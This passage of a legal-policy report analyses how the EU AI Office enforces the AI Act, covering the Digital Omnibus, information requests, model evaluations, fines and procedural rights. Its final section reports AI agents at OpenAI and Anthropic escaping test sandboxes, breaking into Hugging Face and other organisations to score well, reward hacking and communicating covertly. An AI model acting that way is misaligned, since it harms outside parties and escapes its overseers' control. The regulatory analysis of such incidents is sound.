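The largest change to enforcement concerns products rather than models. The 2024 Act allowed the AI Office to supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and the model inside it. National authorities could also act, so 27 countries could have examined ChatGPT separately. The Omnibus gives the Office sole authority over such systems and extends it to systems whose model comes from another company in the same corporate group.

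The Office is now also the only authority under the Act for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined by the Digital Services Act. This applies regardless of who developed the model, so an assistant built into Instagram would fall under the Office even if Meta had licensed the model from another company.

National authorities still supervise companies that build on someone else's model, as well as most organisations that only use an AI system. The table applies these rules to some typical cases.

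| Case | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's chatbot, built on OpenAI's model | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that a German start-up builds on OpenAI's model | German authority |
| A French employer that uses OpenAI's chatbot to sort applications | French authority, as regards the employer |
| An AI assistant built into a very large social network | AI Office |
| A medical device whose maker also developed the model | National authority |

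The last case is one of several exceptions for systems built on the same company's model. The others cover systems used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. These areas already have specialised supervisors, and governments are reluctant to let the Commission oversee their police or courts. The Commission had proposed an exception only for regulated products.

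The Commission had also wanted to define the Office's powers later, in an implementing act, but lawmakers put them in the law itself, in four new articles. The Office can demand information, order a company to give access to a system, and inspect its premises in the EU, where officials can copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can accept binding commitments instead of continuing a case. If it finds a breach, it can order changes, impose fines and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies.

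Some of these powers go further than those the Commission has over models. Articles 88 to 94 do not let officials search a model developer's offices. The highest fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while a company that sells a banned AI system can be fined up to 7% or €35 million. The Office may use what it learns about a product for any purpose under the Act, which appears to include a case about the model inside it.

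The most important limit on the Office's powers is that the high-risk rules do not apply yet, so for now it can mainly enforce the prohibitions and the transparency rules against these products. If a platform's AI is also being investigated under the Digital Services Act, officials may share evidence between the two cases only with the company's consent. National authorities can ask the Office to examine a product. The Office must tell them within four months whether it will act, and it can decline if it gives reasons.

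The European Commission expected the new tasks to require 53 staff, 15 of whom it would move from other jobs. These posts do not add to the capacity for supervising models. The final law entitles the Office to "adequate resources" but guarantees no money, because the resources are subject to the normal budget procedure. Lawmakers also called for enough permanent experts, but the enforcement jobs advertised for 2027 start with one-year contracts.

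### The separate proposal on data

On 19 November 2025 the Commission also proposed a second omnibus, on data, which would change the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It would confirm that developers can train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" that people's own interests do not outweigh, and if people can object. It would also allow some sensitive data, such as health information, to remain in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. These changes could matter more to model developers than anything in the AI omnibus, because developers train models on huge collections of web pages that inevitably contain personal details. But the proposal is separate from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which contains none of these terms. That regulation has one narrower provision, which allows developers to use sensitive data when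 this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by the app developers' association ACT, complained that the relationship between the AI Act and the GDPR was otherwise still unclear.

### Retreat, bought time or a stronger regulator?

The Omnibus is a retreat on high-risk systems. People will wait up to 16 months longer for promised protections, and some products will never have to meet the requirements. Lobbying was not the only justification for the delay, since the standards were missing. But the EU could have kept the dates for requirements that companies can meet without standards, such as keeping records of what a system does.

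In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticised the law from the other side. She called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that they only delay the Act's problems, which lie in its design. In her view, the same standards have to work in fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, and too few bodies are qualified to certify products under several EU laws at once. Companies that could not comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives. She added that this uncertainty favours firms with enough lawyers and money to deal with it.

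ACT similarly argued that a later deadline does not make compliance cheaper. Estimates cited during the debate put the cost for a single high-risk product at hundreds of thousands of euros. Raposo and ACT are right that more time alone solves little, but it does help if the standards bodies use it. They finished the first standard for high-risk systems in October 2026, a month after Raposo wrote.

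Her criticism is less convincing when applied to models. She objected that only a few leading developers can tell with confidence whether a model exceeds the 10^25 threshold. Few others need a precise estimate, because a rough calculation can show that a model is far below the threshold. She also gave little weight to the AI Office's new powers, although she praised the ban on sexual deepfakes for closing a real gap.

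SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) noted that the proposal would give the AI Office "more clout", and the final law gives it even more. One regulator can now examine both a chatbot and the model behind it, and a company cannot play national authorities off against each other. The drawback is that no national authority can take over the case if the Office is too busy or too cautious to act against a major chatbot.

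### What the delay means for the rules on models

The duties for models are legally independent of the high-risk rules. A developer must test for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents whether or not anyone uses its model for hiring. But the two sets of rules were meant to support each other in practice, and delaying the high-risk rules weakens that support in three places.

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to the downstream companies that build on them. A firm that makes hiring software will need detailed answers about bias and accuracy once it has to prove that its product complies. Until that duty begins in December 2027, the firm has less reason to insist on those answers, and the written agreements under Article 25 are not yet compulsory.

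Requests from national authorities could also have shown the AI Office which models were causing problems in real products. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the Office to obtain that information, and the Office must reply within 30 days. There will be few such requests, and few incident reports from the makers of high-risk systems, before the high-risk rules apply. Those reports might have revealed a fault that a model's developer had missed or kept quiet about.

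The delay also affects the Commission's credibility. The Commission ruled out a delay in July 2025 and proposed one in November, so companies have reason to think that enough pressure can move other dates too. But in the same negotiations, negotiators left the dates for the model rules unchanged, even though the US government and dozens of European companies had attacked those rules.

The delay weakens the safety duties in Article 55 the least. Developers must look for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control in the model itself, and the AI Office can investigate these dangers without waiting for a national authority. The delay may even help slightly in the short term, because the Office will not have to enforce the high-risk rules against chatbots while it handles its first cases about models.

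## The first use of enforcement powers, from August 2026

On 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began, the Commission gained the power to enforce them. Articles 88 to 94 of the Act let it demand information, test models and require changes, and Article 101 lets it impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that the AI Office's powers over prohibited AI practices began on the same day. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the powers start in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

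By early December 2026 the Office had publicly used only the mildest of these powers, the request for information.

### Requesting information

The Office can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or for anything else it needs to judge whether a provider complies. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and to warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue", a formal conversation with the company, before sending a request.

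The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the Panel needs for its own work. At least a third of the Panel's members must agree, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Panel has 60 members, so at least 20 must agree.

In practice the Commission seems to request information in two stages. Mätzler reported that it headed its first letters "Simple request for information". If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for failing to answer, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. EU competition law has a similar system, under which a company can be fined for giving a misleading reply to a simple request, but can be fined for not replying only if the request is binding.

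The AI Act does not make this distinction. Article 91 has only one kind of request, which the provider "shall" answer, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with it. The Commission could therefore argue that a company had broken the law by ignoring the first letter. Giving companies a second chance delays the Commission by a few weeks but strengthens its position if a company later goes to court.

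### Testing the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to conduct its own evaluation of a model to check compliance, if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Office must consult the AI Board first but does not need its consent. An investigation of systemic risks does not require an earlier request for information, so the Office could go straight to testing a model it considered dangerous.

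The Act mentions access through an API and to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the detailed procedure, also lets the Commission demand the model weights, access to the servers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while testers interact with it. Testers can receive every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also set a minimum speed, so that a company cannot provide access that is too slow for thorough testing.

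The Commission can require the company to switch off logs of what the testers do. This is a sensible precaution, because a company that could read the test questions might train its model to pass the test.

Before appointing outside experts to do the testing, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would have excluded many of the few people who know how to test these models, since developers are their main customers. The company under investigation can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

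### Ordering changes

The next power is to require a company to act. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and authorised representatives;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level;
- restrictions on the model's availability, or its withdrawal or recall.

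The article uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If a developer has poor security or inadequate tests, the Commission apparently cannot simply tell it to comply, as it can with a missing copyright policy. It has to evaluate the model first, restrict it or fine the company. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* reproduces recital 164, which refers to enforcing providers' obligations in general through such measures. Officials could cite the recital to support a broader reading, but a recital cannot create a power that the article lacks.

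During a structured dialogue, a company whose model carries systemic risk can offer commitments to address that risk. The Commission can then make them binding and close the matter without issuing an order. This would often be the quickest way to improve the company's safety practices, but it could also let the company avoid a formal finding that it broke the law.

The implementing regulation adds interim measures for emergencies. The Commission can act before opening proceedings, on initial evidence of a breach, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can prevent a model from reaching the market. This is the closest it comes to a power to stop a release in advance, since developers otherwise need no approval. These powers may be open to challenge, because Article 101 lets the Commission adopt "detailed arrangements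 and procedural safeguards" but does not mention interim measures.

### Working out the fine

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = the larger of (0.03 × annual turnover) and €15 million

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
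| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €30 billion | €900 million | €900 million | 3% |

The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the company, the larger the maximum fine is as a share of its turnover. Christoph (2026) calculated in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Using the previous year's turnover helps companies that are growing fast. If a developer's revenue triples in a year, the maximum is only 1% of its current revenue.

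These are maximums. The Commission must set the actual amount according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow until a company complies, but it sets no rate for them, unlike the Digital Omnibus for AI products.

The Commission can fine a company on four grounds: breaking the Act's rules for models, refusing a measure under Article 93, denying access for an evaluation, or failing to answer a request for information properly. The last is a separate offence and does not require any fault in the model. For example, if a developer tells the Office that outside evaluators had 20 days to test its model when they had five, the Commission can fine it for the false answer even if five days would have been enough under Article 55. The Commission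 can also fine a company for careless mistakes, and the company remains responsible for what its lawyers submit.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four offences, although Christoph gives a lower one, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access. The high maximum matters because the Office relies heavily on what companies tell it in writing. Orrick (2024) pointed out that the Office, unlike the Commission's teams for the Digital Services Act, has no direct power to interview a model provider's staff or inspect its premises. A company that expected only a small fine for a misleading answer might decide to give one and pay the fine.

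### What a company can do in its defence

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in an existing EU regulation on product checks. The Commission must therefore give a provider a chance to respond before taking a measure against it, except in an emergency.

Proceedings that could end in a fine have more detailed rules. The Commission published them on 21 July 2026, and they took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, had told the Commission in April that the draft "would benefit from significant improvements".

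The Commission first sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. That is tight for a case worth €900 million, but annexes of evidence do not count towards the page limit, and the company can ask for more time.

After receiving the findings, the company can see the documents cited in them, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the full file, and they may not share it with the company that hired them. This restriction protects rivals, because the file in a case against one developer might contain another's test results or security details. Even the outside lawyers cannot see the internal documents of the Commission or the Scientific Panel.

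The Commission has five years after a breach ends to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts this period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years. The Commission has no deadline for finishing a case. If it finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision, but it can reopen them if the company misled it or broke its commitments, or if the model's risks changed significantly.

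A company that is fined can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The requests of August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Some reports give 29 August, possibly because Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, but she had already announced them to Euractiv on 26 August.

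More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received information requests from the EU, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission did not name the companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the Commission described the requests as a step that could precede a formal investigation.

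The first of two sets of questions concerned copyright and transparency, and went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Office was therefore finally pursuing the duty to publish these summaries, which many large developers had been ignoring when Blankvoort and colleagues checked in January. The summaries are a good place to start because checking whether one is missing takes minutes and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

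Mätzler reported that providers of models with systemic risk received a second, additional set of questions, on safety and their Article 55 duties. Virkkunen described the subjects in the August interview and in two speeches in October. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In Dublin on 14 October, she listed the subjects as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

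| Subject | What the Commission wants to know |
|---|---|
| Security | How developers protect their models, digitally and physically, from theft by people or by AI, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of |
| Outside evaluation | How much access developers give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company |
| Monitoring | How developers watch the use of a model after its release |

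These questions closely match the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which is further evidence that the Office treats the Code as its standard. The questions about outside evaluation are particularly useful because they let the Office learn how often developers rely on the Code's two exemptions, which developers can otherwise claim with little public attention.

Not every leading developer received a request in August. Virkkunen said that the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Cornelißen (2026), drawing on a report by Agence Europe, writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact. The first formal step was therefore aimed mostly at the companies the Office knew least about, which may not have been the ones with the most dangerous models. Constantin, citing Euronews, wrote that OpenAI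 and Anthropic had received requests by October, after the Office found their voluntary documents about the summer's incidents insufficient.

Article 101 makes it an offence to give misleading information in response to a request under Article 91, so it probably does not cover what a company says in an informal meeting. An official may learn more in such a meeting, but has less reason to trust the information.

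### Complaints and whistleblowers

The Office also needs information from people outside a company's legal department, and it has opened three channels for this. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes them.

Anyone can use the public complaint tool to report a suspected breach in the areas where the Office has sole authority. For example, an author who cannot find a developer's training summary could use it. The Act does not oblige the Office to open a case in response.

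The second channel is for downstream companies, which can complain that a model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. A maker of hiring software might complain if its supplier refused to explain the model's limitations. If such a complaint leads to proceedings, the company can comment before the Commission closes them. Downstream companies are well placed to notice gaps in documentation, but many will hesitate to accuse a supplier their product depends on.

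The whistleblower tool lets people who work with AI providers report breaches securely and confidentially, as the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended. It could matter more than the other two channels, because the Office cannot question engineers itself, and an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a written answer is false. But many of the relevant employees work in the US, where EU protection against retaliation will probably do little to help them.

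The Commission does not appear to have published figures on how often people use any of the three channels.

### The dispute over pace

The Office has kept up the informal contacts of its cooperative first year. Cooperation helps a small regulator because companies can explain in an afternoon what officials might need weeks to work out from documents, and because a company that expects fair treatment is more likely to report its own mistakes.

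The Commission's statements have become stronger than its actions. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", Cornelißen reported. Regnier also said that the Commission could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases", and that the Act was "fully enforced". Cornelißen thought it was new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. But the Commission had sent only requests for information by then, so "fully enforceable" would have been more accurate. In Dublin a month later, Virkkunen said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

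Members of the European Parliament who negotiated the Act wanted stronger enforcement. Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post, and called on the Office to use its powers more actively, 高 reported. Axel Voss, who had earlier criticised the Office's staffing, has also criticised the level of enforcement.

The most specific demands came in the November open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, along with researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued, in Uuk's summary, that systemic risk had changed drastically during the year, as new models acquired dangerous hacking abilities and AI systems attacked European computers. They wanted independent checks on developers' claims, and they wanted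 the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, removal from the market and fines.

A request for information verifies very little by itself, because the reply is still the company's own account. The threat of a fine discourages lies, but somebody has to be able to detect them. An evaluation would let the Office compare a developer's reported results with its own. The cybersecurity agency ENISA had begun testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen. Those tests give the EU some independent evidence about the models' hacking abilities, though the access seems to rest on the companies' consent rather than on Article 92.

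The Commission can argue that under the AI Act it should request information before it tests for compliance, and that a badly prepared case could fail in court. These reasons justify the order of its steps but do not explain how long it should wait between them. If it suspects a systemic risk, it can begin an evaluation without sending another round of information requests.

In May, Christoph had set some tests for the Office's first moves. One was whether it would send requests routinely, to establish a baseline, or wait for something to go wrong. It did some of each, sending copyright questions to a large group and safety questions after a summer of incidents. Another was whether companies that had not signed the Code would face closer scrutiny, as the guidelines had warned. The Office seems to have chosen recipients mainly by how much contact it already had with them, so refusing to sign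 did not visibly bring a company more attention.

The closest precedent for the timetable is the Digital Services Act.

| Step | Digital Services Act | AI Act's rules for models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission can enforce the duties | Late August 2023 | 2 August 2026 |
| First known formal request for information | October 2023, to X | 24 August 2026 |
| First formal proceedings | December 2023, against X | None announced by early December 2026 |
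| First fine for breaking the duties | December 2025, €120 million against X | None by early December 2026 |

The AI Office sent its first requests sooner than its counterparts did under the Digital Services Act, and four months without formal proceedings is not yet unusually slow. But the first fine under that Act took about 27 months. At the same pace, the first fine for a model provider would come around November 2028, more than three years after providers' duties began. The AI Office may need longer because, as Christoph noted, the Digital Services Act team had more staff and experience from competition cases, while qualified evaluators of frontier models are scarce.

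A fine in late 2028 would probably punish conduct involving a model that few people still used. Binding commitments or interim measures could change a company's behaviour much sooner, and the Commission can use either without first imposing a fine.

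## The 2026 AI agent break-ins and the limits of the law

The AI Office's first formal proceedings will probably concern AI agents that escaped from tests in summer 2026 and hacked outside organisations. These cases are difficult because the break-ins happened during testing, much of which the Act excludes, and because OpenAI had not released one of the models involved.

### What happened

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. Researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and had confined the agents to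 a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face without human instruction, apparently to find information that would help them score well on the test.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that made its conduct look worse. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw models escaping from the sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI also stated that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident", a statement that matters a great deal for the legal dispute.

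In the other case, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny describes it only as a recent model and does not say whether Anthropic had already released it. Zhang Ying writes that Meta's Muse Spark also got into outside systems during evaluations that summer, but the reported inquiry covers only OpenAI and Anthropic.

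### How officials found out

Brando Benifei complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI also informed the AI Office, according to Bastians and Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, describes the filing as a serious incident report. Benifei's complaint and these accounts can both be true if the report arrived after the blog post, or if the Office had it and members of the European Parliament did not.

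Anthropic also announced its own case and voluntarily gave documents to the Office. Constantin does not mention a formal incident report from Anthropic. The Code prescribes what a formal report must cover, but a company decides what to include in documents it provides voluntarily.

### From voluntary documents to possible proceedings

Euronews reported on 14 October that the Office had judged both companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The news agency dpa-AFX had reported the demand five days earlier in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It is unclear when the requests went out. Stanciuc (2026) dates them to October in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, while Zhang says both companies received the first requests in August.

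In November the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk, its spokesperson said the new questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The question about numbers suggests that officials doubted they had heard about every case. They had some reason to, because OpenAI had not formally reported at least one other incident. The question about effects in the EU matters legally because Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level" and Hugging Face is an American company. Many European developers use its platform, but the Commission would be in a stronger position if one of the organisations attacked was based in the EU or if the agents had reached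 Europeans' data.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic", Stanciuc wrote on 6 December. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions.

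| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI sees models escaping from the sandbox and lets the evaluation continue |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |
| 9 to 14 October | News reports reveal the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins |
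| November | The Commission asks both companies further questions |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings may open in December or January |

### The argument that the Act does not apply

Lawyers who doubt that the Commission has a case start with Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act research, testing and development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. A cybersecurity evaluation inside a laboratory is testing in the ordinary sense.

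The Act's definitions support the same conclusion. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", in the text quoted by DAC Beachcroft. A provider is a company that places a model on the market. Zhang argues that, together, these definitions mean every duty in Chapter V, including documentation, testing, security and incident reporting, applies only once a model is released. On this reading, OpenAI was not legally the provider of its research model, however dangerous the model was.

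The exclusion is reasonable because, without it, a university group or a start-up would need legal paperwork for every experiment, and most experiments never become products. Legislators in 2024 also assumed that a company would build a model, test it in private and then release it to the public. In the Hugging Face case, however, the public was exposed to the model during private testing.

### The argument that it does

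The Commission has several possible answers, and some are much better than others.

The most straightforward argument against applying the exclusion is that Article 2(8) covers testing only before release. OpenAI appears to have been selling access to GPT-5.6 Sol when it tested the model in July, so the exclusion no longer applied. OpenAI could reply that it tested a different version from the one it sold, because it had removed the filters. Arnold and Llerena do describe the agents as systems not yet available to the public. But filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs are normally part of the system around the model, and Chapter V regulates the model itself.

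Article 55 also requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its release or use. The Commission seems to favour this argument. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with its plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A defender of the exclusion can reply that development continues after release, so the word still has a meaning even if everything earlier is exempt. That reply is less convincing because developers may have to notify the Commission of a model before they finish training it, so legislators evidently expected some duties to begin before release.

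The Commission's guidelines support the broader view. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), they treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and continuing through all later development and use. The Act could then cover even the unreleased model. If OpenAI built it from the same pre-training run as a model it already sold, officials could treat both as stages of one model that was already on the market. They would need to know how OpenAI trained it, which they can ask in a request for information. But the guidelines are not binding, and a court could reject this approach.

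Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on the website HealthManagement.org, describes such testing as a temporary trial, and the Act's definition refers to trials outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The agents affected the real world, but only because OpenAI's closed test environment failed. That is hard to describe as a real-world trial unless the company knew that its sandbox leaked and continued anyway. OpenAI did have a warning of this in May, so it could still be argued that the exemption does not apply.

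### Models that stay inside the company

The hardest question concerns a model that a developer uses but does not offer to anyone else. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, calls this common practice *internal deployment*. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and developers now use their strongest models to write code and help build the next ones.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis for Apollo Research, leans towards the view that the Act covers internal deployment but considers the question open. Under the Act, a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union". A developer whose European staff use an unreleased system might therefore already be subject to the Act. On Pistillo's reading, the Act exempts research and testing only until internal use begins. It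 also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

This reading is weak in the present cases for two reasons. First, "putting into service" applies to AI systems, while Article 55 concerns models, for which the Act mentions only placing on the market. Second, "putting into service" requires use in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in the United States. Pistillo explores another route, through systems whose output is used in the EU.

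Recital 97 is more helpful on models, because its exemption for internal use does not cover models with systemic risk or those essential to a product offered to others. The Commission's guidelines also list some internal use as a way of placing a model on the market, as Freshfields noted. If OpenAI's engineers relied on the research model to build or run ChatGPT, officials could argue that it was essential to a product on sale in Europe. That argument would be harder to make if researchers had only tested the model, and a recital cannot override Article 2(8) in any case.

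Andrš (2026) concludes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume an unreleased model is outside the Act. This is sound advice for companies, which have to plan for an unfavourable ruling, but it is a weaker basis for a fine, because the Commission has to prove that the Act applied.

The arguments lead to different results for each model.

| Argument | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's unreleased model | Anthropic's model |
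|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release is exempt | Fails if Sol was already on the EU market | OpenAI's best defence | Works only if Anthropic had not released the model |
| Article 55 covers risks from development | Applies | Applies if OpenAI later releases the model, and perhaps earlier | Applies clearly after release, and perhaps earlier |
| The lifecycle starts with pre-training | Adds little, since Sol is covered anyway | Could help if the model shares its pre-training with one already on sale | Could help in the same way if the model was unreleased |
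| Real-world testing is not exempt | Adds little | Weak, because OpenAI meant to isolate the test | Stronger if Anthropic deliberately connected the test to the internet |
| Internal use can trigger the duties | Adds little | Possible if staff relied on the model to provide products | Possible on the same condition if the model was unreleased |

The Commission therefore has a fairly safe case about Sol but an uncertain one about the model that did more of the damage. The cases are difficult to separate because agents built on both models took part in the same attack. Officials would have to establish what Sol contributed, using records that OpenAI holds.

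### Did the companies assess the risk properly?

If the Act applies, OpenAI looks most vulnerable on the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The break-in involved both cyber offence and loss of control, two of the four risks that every signatory of the Code's safety chapter must assess. An agent that escapes a sandbox without harming anyone is clearly a near miss, which can oblige a signatory to revisit its assessment. OpenAI had such near misses in late May, weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

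Zhang adds a more serious allegation. Safety experts who examined the case found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communication between agents during tests in May but let training continue, so the behaviour became part of the model's weights. OpenAI's own report listed unauthorised communication among four kinds of misaligned behaviour, along with excessive persistence and reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the designers did not intend). OpenAI called the episode a warning shot, which Zhang thinks avoids the question of whether the company's safety culture had failed.

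In OpenAI's defence, Article 55 and the Code require demanding tests, and a cyber test with every filter switched on would reveal little. If the Commission punished developers whenever a demanding test went wrong, developers would have a reason to run easier ones. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with reporting duties that begin only when a company carries out a risk assessment, since the company can avoid them by assessing less.

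But the Commission can accept the test itself and still ask whether OpenAI had assessed the danger of running it, whether the sandbox was strong enough for models of that ability, and why nobody stopped the evaluation after the first escapes. Similarly, regulators expect a chemical company that has to test explosives to do so in a suitable building.

OpenAI could also argue that the risk was not systemic, because the agents broke into only one platform and, according to Arnold and Llerena, caused limited financial damage. But a developer had to assess the risk of harm, not just the harm that occurred. Agents able to break into a well-known technology company could presumably have broken into many others.

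Much less is public about Anthropic's assessment. Access to three organisations suggests this was more than a single accident, but the legal question depends on when staff noticed the first intrusion and what they did next. An answer to the Commission's November question about changed safety practices would help, because a company's later improvements often show what was missing before.

### Was their cybersecurity adequate?

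Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity "for the model and its physical infrastructure". Legislators mainly wanted to protect models from theft. In these cases the models attacked other people's computers, and nobody has reported that the models' weights left the company.

The Commission could still argue that a sandbox that fails to contain an agent is a security failure. The Code requires signatories to guard against a model copying its own weights out of the company, and an agent that can reach the internet without permission has passed one of the barriers against that. In its requests, the AI Office also asked whether models run in environments they cannot escape, which suggests that officials consider containment part of security.

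This would be a harder case to win than one on risk assessment, because the agents used a previously unknown software flaw that no company could have fixed in advance. The time between the first escapes in May and the attack in July is again a problem for OpenAI, which would have to explain what it did after discovering a hole in its defences.

### Did they have to report the incidents?

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that it was reportable, while Hennis thinks the Act may not have required a report.

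The disagreement starts with the definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) noted has many vague or undefined terms. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. A break-in could count as serious harm to property, but the Act sets no threshold for how much harm is serious. A break-in could also breach obligations that protect fundamental rights, for example if the agents obtained personal data covered by EU privacy law.

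The Code removes much of this doubt for its signatories, which include both companies, because it sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI made its public announcement five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI met the deadline if it first suspected its own agents on 16 July and informed the Office by 21 July. If its staff had connected the agents with an outside attack before 16 July, the report was late.

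However, the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches may go further than the Act, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act. If only an unreleased model had taken part, OpenAI could also have used the research exclusion to argue that it had no duty to report anything. Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable, even though this one was.

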